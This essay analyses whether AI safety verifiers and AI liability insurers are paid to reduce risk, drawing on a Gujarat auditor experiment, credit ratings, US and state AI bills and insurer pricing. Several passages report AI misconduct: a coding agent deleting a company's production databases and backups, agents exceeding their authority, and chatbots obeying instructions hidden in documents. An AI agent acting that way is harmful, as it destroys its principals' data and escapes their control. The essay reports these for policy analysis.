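The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant picked the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

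The four economists worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly selected 233 of the plants for a different system and left the other 240 with the old one. In the new system:

- the plant no longer picked its auditor, because the researchers assigned auditors at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could not reward or punish them;
- independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
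- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates, fine solid matter in the smoke. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, a sign that auditors were making them up. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that the incentives were more of a problem than the auditors' skill or character.

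Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the plants that had polluted the most. An honest report therefore had a social value that a false one lacked, although both met the legal requirement and the plant would have preferred the false one.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI, partly because the economists changed several things together and could not say how much each one contributed. Smokestack emissions also have a true value that a second engineer can measure the following week, while no instrument measures how likely an AI model is to deceive its developer. Two honest evaluators might reach different results on the same model because their methods differ. That makes back-checks harder to interpret in AI, and a lenient evaluator harder to detect.

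### High profits and poor accuracy in credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies sell opinions on whether a borrower will repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid for these opinions by subscription. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the debt, so, like the auditors in Gujarat, they were paid by the firms they judged. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the plan for IVOs repeats this mistake, which let issuers shop for the agency most likely to approve their securities.

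The arrangement was very profitable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's, one of the three big rating agencies, earned $199 million from rating complex products such as mortgage-backed securities in 2000 and $887 million in 2006. In the mid-2000s, the company kept more than half of its revenue as operating profit. But its ratings were very inaccurate, and it later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A, its top grade, in 2006.

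The penalties against the credit rating agencies came late and were affordable. S&P settled for $1.375 billion in 2015. In 2017, Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle claims by the US government and a group of states over its pre-crisis ratings, slightly less than its 2006 revenue from rating the products at issue. Both remain among the dominant agencies.

The law helped protect the rating agencies. From 1975, US regulators let banks and brokers use ratings only from agencies recognised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which for decades recognised very few. Many investors therefore needed a rating whether or not they trusted it. In terms of the formula, the agencies were selling U, the issuer's permission to reach those investors, and could keep selling it after c had fallen.

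### Why Underwriters Laboratories kept its standards

People who favour private certification of AI usually cite a more encouraging example, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of electrical products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894, when electric wiring was new and burning down buildings they had insured. Weil stresses that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers, who would pay for its mistakes.

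UL's income later shifted to manufacturers, who now pay to have their own products tested. Its commercial arm, UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The non-profit parent sold about $946 million of shares in the offering and kept control. UL Solutions reported revenue of $2.87 billion and net income of $345 million for 2024, a margin of 12%. Those figures include its software and advisory work as well as testing and certification.

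UL and the rating agencies were both paid first by those who bore the risk and later by those they assessed. According to Weil, this change did little harm at UL because the person who buys a toaster is usually the person whose kitchen would burn. Buyers therefore want a mark they can trust, and manufacturers pay for serious tests to satisfy them. A rogue AI model, however, might attack a company that never used it, so the developer's customers would have little reason to insist on a strict certifier.

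This argument is persuasive about AI, but it is incomplete because it doesn't fit the rating agencies. Investors in mortgage securities lost money and still did not discipline the agencies. The speed of feedback probably explains part of the difference. A faulty toaster design can start fires in many homes within months, so a careless laboratory gets caught. The mortgage ratings looked fine for years and then nearly all failed together. Regulators had also made ratings compulsory for many buyers, so demand did not depend on trust. Some demand for UL's testing is compulsory too, since US workplace rules require approved laboratories to test many electrical products, but UL also inspects factories after approval to check that the products still match what it tested.

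A clinic that buys an AI transcription tool is in the position of the toaster buyer, because it suffers when the tool fails and will soon notice. A certifier of such tools could earn a steady income doing honest work, which is what the weak form of the claim requires. A certifier of protection against engineered pandemics would have customers who bear little of the risk, and it might go decades without feedback.

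### How law creates customers

Legislatures can require strict testing for dangers to third parties if customers won't demand it. By late 2026 several had tried, with uneven results.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July but has not passed Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. Instead, after Democrats won both houses in the midterms, Trahan began rewriting the bill. The version she outlined on 19 November would preserve stricter state laws, many of which the original would have overridden. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished. By 1 December, Obernolte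 had not agreed to the changes and Trahan was prepared to proceed without him, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a Washington event where a Utah legislator was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and a privacy advocate did not expect one to be signed in that time. An IVO that hired staff now in expectation of federal business would be taking a considerable risk.

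Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most likely buyers of these audits, took part in negotiating the law, so they helped decide what they will have to buy. The audits could still be rigorous, since they cost a large developer very little compared with computing, and it may prefer one clear legal duty to fifty vague ones. But companies that help write the law are unlikely to ask for auditors they cannot choose.

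California's SB 813 would have created demand for certification by shielding developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom, a non-profit that has drafted model legislation for IVOs, backed the bill, which failed in the 2026 session, according to Weil.

Connecticut passed a milder version. Its governor signed Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law, on 27 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). Some parts, including protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, took effect on 1 October, according to Connecticut Public's *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (2026). The verification pilot was due to run from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's April analysis of the bill (2026). The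 state may approve up to five IVOs, each of which proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk it considers acceptable and how it will measure them.

Connecticut does not require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Their incentive to do so is that, if a private person sues over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the developer may show the court its verification, provided the IVO was approved to check for that kind of harm. A developer may not do this if it behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored its corrections. Verification does not help in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency. Few private claims over AI harm have led to payment so far, so evidence that might help in some of them is probably worth little. The pilot could easily end up with five approved IVOs that have hardly any clients.

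According to Keith, Utah legislators are considering compulsory audits and how to handle the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay the auditor. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure. He has an interest in delay, but he is right that requiring companies to buy an undefined service would tend to favour whoever sells the cheapest version.

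### Who gains from a licence and who from a shield

A licence benefits its holder by keeping competitors out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that refused to hire an IVO could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A sole licensed IVO could therefore charge far more than its $8.4 million in costs before a developer would rather risk the penalty, at least until a court ordered the developer to comply. With ten licensed rivals, the fee would fall towards cost and the gain would pass to developers. An IVO's earnings would depend mostly on how many licences the government issued, and not directly on how much danger the IVO removed.

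Competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) lowers their fees but can also weaken their standards. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own tests and methods, so a developer could pick the IVO whose approach suited it best. Regulators would have to choose between licensing a few well-paid IVOs with some independence and many cheap ones with little.

A liability shield mainly benefits the developer. The developer in the previous section faced a 1% yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster and expected to pay $100 million a year in damages. A complete shield would therefore be worth $100 million a year to the developer, whether or not the certificate reflected any improvement in safety. A certifier that captured 30% of that value would earn $30 million a year, four times what the seller in that example earned for halving the risk.

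Victims could still be better off with the shield. Without it, they expect losses of $500 million a year and compensation of $100 million, a net loss of $400 million. If the certifier's standard halved the risk, their losses would fall to $250 million, and they would be better off even without compensation. If the standard didn't reduce the risk at all, they would be $100 million worse off. In this example, the standard has to cut the risk by a fifth for victims to break even. The case for a shield depends on the accuracy of the certificate, but the shield gives the developer a strong reason to prefer an inaccurate one. Weil adds that a shielded developer would do only what earned the shield and stop looking for other ways to reduce risk.

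Supporters of IVOs know about the conflict of interest and answer that the government can revoke a licence. Fathom (2026) argues that competition will push verifiers to keep improving their methods, while the threat of losing a licence will keep them honest. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, sees the flexibility as the bill's main strength, because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date.

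Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a reason to report weaknesses. It could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. In the earlier calculation, the evaluator mainly feared a disaster that would expose its mistake, and such a disaster might never happen. A regulator could revoke the licence without waiting for one, so the chance of exposure could rise well above the 7% at which honesty became profitable.

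The FRONTIER Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim proved that wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Critics could fairly object that this favours the certifiers. The protection would weaken deterrence only modestly, though, because a catastrophe under the bill starts at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a small IVO could pay for only a fraction of that. Revocation would also still take away its business. But with most of these lawsuits barred, deterrence would depend almost entirely on the regulator.

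Weil replies that a regulator able to detect a lenient IVO would need its own experts and the independence to stand up to very powerful companies. A government with such people would have much less need for IVOs. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that the firm judging the risk would lose money if it misjudged it.

His objection is strong, though the Gujarat experiment suggests that checking auditors' work can take less expertise than he fears. Independent engineers there repeated only a sample of the smokestack readings, and the auditors did not know which ones. Similarly, the bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But it leaves out the parts of the Gujarat reforms that changed who held power over the auditor.

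| | Old system in Gujarat | Reformed system in Gujarat | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The plant | Random assignment | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool, at a fixed fee | The developer |
| Repeat checks | No routine check | A random sample | When the Under Secretary orders one |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Yes, in the second year | None, though an IVO can lose its licence |

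The bill separately forbids paying auditors based on the result when they do the yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Those regulations could require random repeat checks without a change to the law. Assigning IVOs at random would be harder because the bill has each developer hire its own.

The revisions that Trahan outlined in November would expand independent verification and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast. Fathom had asked for earlier intervention of this kind in July. Such intervention would make an honest report more useful, because the original bill gives the government few ways to act on an unfavourable one before a catastrophe is imminent. The developer would still pay the IVO that evaluates it.

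## How AI liability insurance is priced and who earns from it

Weil prefers liability insurers to licensed verifiers because insurers have their own money at stake. But insurers earn their income from premiums, which fall when the risk falls, and this limits how much they can gain from making AI safer.

### From expected claims to a premium

An insurer first estimates a year's expected claims by multiplying the chance of each possible loss by its size and adding up the results. It then adds a loading for its costs and profit to get the premium. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of this for AI agents. Its formula multiplies the likely cost of an incident by the probability of an incident per unit of use, and then by the amount of use. The result is adjusted for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers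 will claim at once, then divided by one minus the insurer's margin. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which sells such cover, though his co-authors include people from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers.

Suppose a group of policies has expected claims of $1 million a year and the loading is 40% of the premium. Expected claims are the other 60%, so the premium is $1 million ÷ 0.6, or $1.67 million, and the loading is $0.67 million. If safety work halves expected claims, the premium falls to $0.83 million and the loading to $0.33 million. The policyholders save $0.83 million a year, of which $0.5 million comes from lower expected claims and $0.33 million from the smaller loading. To recover that lost income, the insurer would have to sell twice as many policies.

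An insurer gains a little if a customer becomes safer in the middle of a policy year, because it keeps the benefit until renewal, when a rival can offer a lower price. It can keep the benefit for longer if it alone knows how safe the customer has become. Trout and colleagues note that private data of this kind is usually valuable in new lines of insurance, but they expect data on AI risk to become outdated within months.

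Insurers also earn money by investing premiums until they pay claims, which can take years in liability insurance. If the insurer paid the $1 million of claims after an average of three years and earned 4% a year until then, it would make about $125,000. Halving the claims would halve this income too.

Selling twice as much cover may be realistic while AI use is growing so quickly. Trout and colleagues describe a rough index in which incidents involving advanced AI about doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Total incidents quadrupled over the two years, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. An insurer that charged by use could have earned more even as each use became safer. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

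An insurer's income rises with the risk that remains after any safety work. For example, cyber insurers raised their prices sharply after a surge in ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. The strong form of the claim requires income to rise instead with the amount of risk a firm removes.

### How the loading divides

Most start-ups selling AI cover don't have the capital to pay large claims, so they act as underwriting agents. They design the policy, assess the customer and set the price on behalf of an established insurer, called the carrier. At Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, such an agent is called a coverholder. A broker finds the policy for the customer, and a reinsurer takes on part of the carrier's risk in return for part of the premium. In cyber insurance, carriers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, according to Trout and colleagues.

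Firms seldom publish how they split the money, so these shares are illustrative. In this example, the broker takes 12% of the premium and the agent 15%, while the carrier and the reinsurer each take half of the remaining premium and pay half of the claims.

| | Claims as expected | After safety work halves claims and the price adjusts | Bad year, with $2 million of claims at the original price |
|---|---|---|---|
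| Broker | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Underwriting agent | $250,000 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Carrier, before its own costs | $108,000 | $54,000 | Loses $392,000 |
| Reinsurer, before its own costs | $108,000 | $54,000 | Loses $392,000 |

The agent knows the most about AI safety, but its commission depends on the size of the premium. It earns the same in the bad year as in the normal one, and half as much once its customers become safer and the premium falls. Many agency contracts add a share of the profit when claims are low, which gives the agent a reason to choose customers carefully, but this bonus shrinks once the premium adjusts to the lower claims.

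Good underwriting can still be very profitable. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quarter paid out an average of only 29% of premiums in claims and legal defence, according to Trout and colleagues. Some of these insurers may have helped customers avoid losses, and others may have chosen customers who were unlikely to have any. Either way, their low payouts support the weak form of the claim, because they show that at least one business built on judging digital risk makes good money.

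### What insurers sell in late 2026

The German reinsurer Munich Re began selling the first dedicated product, aiSure, in 2018. It works like a warranty, paying if a model's accuracy drifts below an agreed threshold or if the model produces discriminatory results, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. One policy covers a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated itself. Policies pay up to $50 million, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

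Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder that launched its standalone policy in April 2025, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation in January. The policy covers other people's losses from a model's errors, defamatory or misleading output, wrong decisions by agents and leaks of private data. It also covers property damage and the cost of defending an investigation under laws such as the EU AI Act.

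A month later, Armilla and Chaucer began selling AI and cyber cover as a package. According to Chaucer and Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026), Armilla's policy provides $25 million or more for failures of AI behaviour, and Chaucer's provides $10 million for cyber incidents. If an event involves both, agreed rules divide the claim by type of harm, so the customer can make an AI claim without using up its cyber cover.

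Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, launched in January 2026 with a policy for medium and large companies that use generative AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) describes it as cover for lawsuits, such as those over copyright or bodily injury. The policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims made while it is in force. Testudo bases its underwriting on past AI litigation, which is still limited.

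Cowbell will start selling a standalone AI liability policy to small and medium-sized US businesses on 1 January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it covers what Cowbell calls an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, leaking data or giving unsafe output. The policy can pay for investigation, money an agent sent to the wrong place and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. It can also pay claims by other people and, where the law allows, some fines.

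Cowbell's trigger addresses a gap in ordinary cyber cover. In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. The most recent surviving copy was three months old. As Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) explains, cyber policies usually assume that an intruder broke in, but this agent had valid credentials. A policy that covers an agent exceeding its authority would be more likely to pay.

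*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers are starting to specialise. Munich Re emphasises model performance, Armilla emphasises errors and wider liability, and Coalition, a cyber insurer, emphasises deepfake fraud. The comparison is based on public descriptions, including material from HSB, a specialist insurer that Munich Re owns, so it shows what insurers advertise and may overstate what they would pay.

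### Prices and the size of the market

Insurers seldom publish prices for AI liability insurance, and many buyers' premiums are not based on AI risk. A technology company can buy standard professional liability cover from an insurer such as Hiscox or Vouch and add an AI endorsement, a clause that changes what the policy covers. The insurer sets the premium from the company's revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a company that sells payroll software.

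Insurers can't reward a company's investment in safety if they can't tell that it lowers the company's risk. Suppose two companies look identical on paper, but one has expected AI losses of $20,000 a year and the other $80,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges both for the average loss of $50,000, which makes the premium about $83,000 if loading is 40% of the premium. The safer company may then decide to go without cover, and if it does, the insurer has to raise the price for the riskier one.

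Better testing could fix this, but Joerg Proeve, the insurance consultant who wrote the Insurance Thought Leadership article, has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts claims. He notes that a model's error rate changes with the test, the model version and the business using it. He thinks the market needs an independent firm to turn technical evidence into something an underwriter can use, much as credit-rating agencies do for lenders. Such a firm could earn a great deal, though the rating agencies' record before 2008 suggests that it could do so even if its assessments were inaccurate.

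In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover for generative AI risks. For a company that now spends $500,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $50,000. If loading takes 40% of that, $30,000 is left for expected claims, enough to cover a 0.12% yearly chance of a $25 million loss.

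Proeve calls the current total of dedicated AI liability premiums "immaterial", and the forecasts for it start from a very low base:

- Bill Pieroni of the technology company DXC expects standalone AI cover to bring in $1 billion in premiums by 2029, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026).
- Deloitte projects about $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, with growth of around 80% a year. That growth rate implies about $140 million in 2026.
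- Gallagher, an insurance broker, cites predictions of up to $4.8 billion by 2032.

Deloitte's projection assumes that AI cover will grow much as cyber insurance did. Even if the projection is right, a 40% loading on $4.7 billion of premiums would leave only about $1.9 billion for all brokers, agents, carriers and reinsurers to share.

### Silent cover and the move to exclude AI

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in ordinary business policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude losses caused by AI. Insurers call this silent AI cover. They did not charge for the risk, so policyholders have been getting the protection more or less free.

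Claims are making AI liability expensive to insure. Risk & Insurance reports that Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, with 137% more filed in 2025 than in 2024. Much of the exposure falls on companies that use AI rather than those that develop it. Vendors typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees, so a company that pays $120,000 a year for an agent and loses $3 million through its mistakes can usually recover no more than $120,000 from the vendor.

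In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording that many US insurers use, released optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes two main forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so a customer hurt by following a chatbot's advice could still have a covered claim.

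The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed wording that excludes claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports similar "absolute" exclusions in policies that protect company directors and in cover for employment claims. More than 60 US insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April.

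A filing gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion, but so far few insurers seem to be doing so. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no plans to apply its exclusion immediately. Insurance Insider's sources rarely saw exclusions in force in the middle of 2026, partly because insurers competing hard for business did not want to offer less cover than their rivals. But Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover by changing definitions, which a policyholder may discover only after making a claim. Some insurers cap AI losses inside a larger policy, so a programme with a $5 million limit pays at most $500,000 on an AI claim.

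In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers to object to AI exclusions. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, called them a "backward step" that would create uncertainty and disputes, and said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh represents the companies that buy cover, so it has a duty to argue for broad policies. It also has a commercial interest in keeping clients insured.

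Exclusions help specialist insurers. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects them to create "repurchase demand", meaning that companies will pay separately for protection that used to come with their general policy. If a company bought back cover for $100,000, insurers would record $100,000 of new AI premiums, but the chance and size of a loss would be the same. Growth in AI premiums is therefore weak evidence that anyone is getting paid to reduce risk.

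A large company could instead set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns and uses to insure itself. Fenwick reports growing interest in captives for AI risks that commercial policies exclude. The parent company then keeps most of the loading but also bears all of the risk.

### Why shared models limit the supply of cover

Insurance is cheap when customers have losses at different times. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 AI loss. Expected claims are $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, $2 million will cover all claims in about 99.8% of years.

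Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it costs each of them $100,000. Expected claims are still $1 million, but in the bad year the insurer needs $100 million. It must raise that money in advance from investors, who want a return for risking it. If they want 8% a year on the amount above expected claims, the cost is $80,000 for the independent customers and $7.9 million for those who share a model. Before any other costs, the price per customer rises from $1,080 in the independent case to $8,920 in the shared one, more than most companies would pay to avoid an average loss of $1,000.

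A large reinsurer can lower the price by using the same capital to back unrelated risks, such as hurricanes. Halving the chance of the flaw would cut the $8,920 by only about 5%, because the insurer would still have to hold enough capital for the bad year. Containment would lower the price much more. If the customers were spread evenly over ten models that failed independently, $20 million would be enough to cover claims in nearly every year, and the price would fall to about $2,500, even though expected claims would be the same.

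That fall in price is worth $6.4 million a year to the group, but any seller of containment will find it hard to collect that money. One customer who switches to a less popular model barely changes the insurer's worst case, so the insurer has little reason to offer a discount. Trout and colleagues call research into correlated failures a public good for the same reason. They estimate that at most 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge when many agents interact.

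AI losses seem more likely to hit many insured businesses together than to occur independently, because three developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supply more than 80% of the models that businesses build on. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but could not price a fault in a widely used model that set off thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues consider many AI perils, including errors and model drift, familiar to insurers, and identify dependence on a few models as the one clearly new obstacle.

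Insurers have responded by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures at the model's developer. Trout and colleagues think this is reasonable for now, although the exclusions may be hard to apply. When an agent gives a customer false information, the cause may be the underlying model or the way the company set up the agent, and nobody can tell which without detailed logs. A company that buys AI cover could also have no protection against the event that would affect the most people.

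The danger may be smaller than these precautions suggest. Many businesses keep a backup model from another developer, and developers usually fix flaws quickly. Insurance Insider's sources expect AI losses to build up gradually, unlike those from NotPetya, the 2017 malware attack that exposed silent cyber cover across the market at once. Gradual losses would be easier for insurers to survive, but they could let underpriced risk accumulate for longer before anyone noticed.

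### Cover for the developers themselves

The largest developers face potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to AI insurers quoted in the story that Hindustan Times carried. Insurers benefit commercially from large estimates, but even a tenth of those amounts would be well above the $300 million or so of cover that OpenAI reportedly has. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times as much, to settle a single copyright case, and is using its own money. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the biggest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

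Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover and, like the developer in the earlier examples, faces a 1% chance each year of a $50 billion disaster. Expected claims are $3 million a year. If the loading is 40% of the premium, the premium is $5 million and the loading is $2 million. If safety work halves the chance of disaster, the world avoids an expected $250 million of harm a year, while the insurers' loading falls by $1 million. The premium would be the same for a $5 trillion disaster, because the policy limit caps what insurers pay, just as a judgment-proof company's assets cap what it pays.

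Higher limits would raise the price quickly. For $5 billion of cover against the same disaster, expected claims would be $50 million a year. An insurer holding nearly $5 billion to back that one policy would also have to pay investors about $400 million a year, at an 8% return. Sharing the policy among many insurers and reinsurers would reduce the cost, but each would still risk a large loss from an event that might also hurt its other customers and its investments.

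Developers still buy the small policies available, partly to reassure regulators and investors. An insurer often tests a model before covering it, so the policy is evidence that an outsider has examined the system and will risk money on it. This benefit is U in the formula, the gain that depends on proof of safety. It can make a $50 million policy worth buying for a developer that could easily pay a $50 million claim itself.

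### An early market or a lasting ceiling

Optimists see these limits as normal for a new kind of insurance. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Insurers now collect about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums. AI cover has developed faster in some respects. Armilla began offering cover of up to $25 million nine months after launching its standalone policy, and in June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Trout and colleagues think individual companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers shared incident data and agreed on standards and policy wording. But they acknowledge that insurers tend to guard their data because it gives them an advantage over rivals.

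Trout and colleagues cite estimates that cyber insurance covers between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. Even among businesses that have it, insurance pays for only 28% of the losses in an average breach. If AI cover developed in the same way, insurers would profit while others bore most of the harm.

Even Trout and colleagues, who are optimistic about AI insurance, expect private insurers to offer only limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that, where they expect governments to provide most of the money. CSIS recommends a federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb. More claims data would help insurers price refund errors and leaked records, but it is unlikely to remove the limit on private cover, because it wouldn't make a trillion-dollar loss affordable or stop thousands of customers from depending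 on the same model.

Both readings are therefore plausible for different losses, and the cases in between are unsettled. The most informative sign would be an insurer agreeing to cover failures at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for thousands of their business customers, with limits well above $50 million. Cyber insurers have for years modelled a comparable event, an outage at a major cloud provider.

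## Whether insurers reduce the risks they cover

Many insurers try to prevent losses as well as pay for them, by inspecting their customers, attaching conditions to cover or funding research. Legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance". If it worked for AI, premiums would pay for safety work that developers do not buy for themselves, and insurers might keep some of the value. The start-up AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built its business on this idea by writing a safety standard for AI agents and arranging cover for those that meet it.

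### AIUC's argument and its business

Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that large companies hesitate to let AI agents deal with their customers because they can't tell how often the agents will go wrong. (Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist are two of AIUC's three founders.) In their account, an insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has to find out or it will lose money, so it needs a written standard for safe agents and audits to check each agent against it. Vendors of good agents get cover on better terms, while vendors of poor ones pay more or get none. An insured vendor can then show its policy to buyers, and the extra sales repay the cost of the safeguards.

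The best recent example for those who argue that insurers reduce risk is copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers from copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises. These promises show that buyers value a financial guarantee. They are weaker evidence that guarantees make the tools safer, because Microsoft's promise moved the cost of a claim from the customer to Microsoft, and the tools may have copied just as much as before.

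AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, combines existing frameworks, including the EU AI Act and the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and adds auditable safeguards for agents. To be certified, an agent must go through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. AIUC bases these on real incidents, such as chatbots inventing answers or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document.

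ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, was the first company to put the insurance into use. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the policy covers the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy, such as giving a caller wrong information. AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the cover, so those insurers, rather than AIUC, would presumably pay most of any claim.

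AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) lists Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, among the other investors. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a short post by a consultant.

Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that AIUC sells audits and liability cover, and that the audit result determines the cover's price and availability. AIUC can therefore earn audit fees and probably a commission on premiums. Safer customers would reduce the commission but not necessarily the audit fees. The audit has the same weakness as other certificates, because the company that wants to pass pays for it. The insurers behind the policy provide a check, since a lax audit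 would cost them money, but they would find out quickly only if claims were frequent.

Kvist told Goldman that he expected a $500 billion market for agent insurance by 2030, about a hundred times Deloitte's projection for AI insurance in 2032. AIUC also gains when insurers and their customers worry more about AI. In July 2026 it published a report that put the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. Some in the industry then called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

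### When prevention outweighs moral hazard

The most careful defence of regulation by insurance for AI is Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, so he has a stake in the answer. He says the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported the work and AIUC did not fund it. In a later essay, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he adds that he completed the research before joining the company.

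According to Trout, an uninsured company can take fewer precautions than would be best for society, for reasons including a race with rivals, a lack of assets to pay damages, the hope of a government bailout, and managers who can't take a rare disaster seriously. Insurance adds moral hazard, but the insurer can respond by charging careless customers more, leaving customers to bear part of each loss, inspecting them, requiring certain safeguards or refusing cover.

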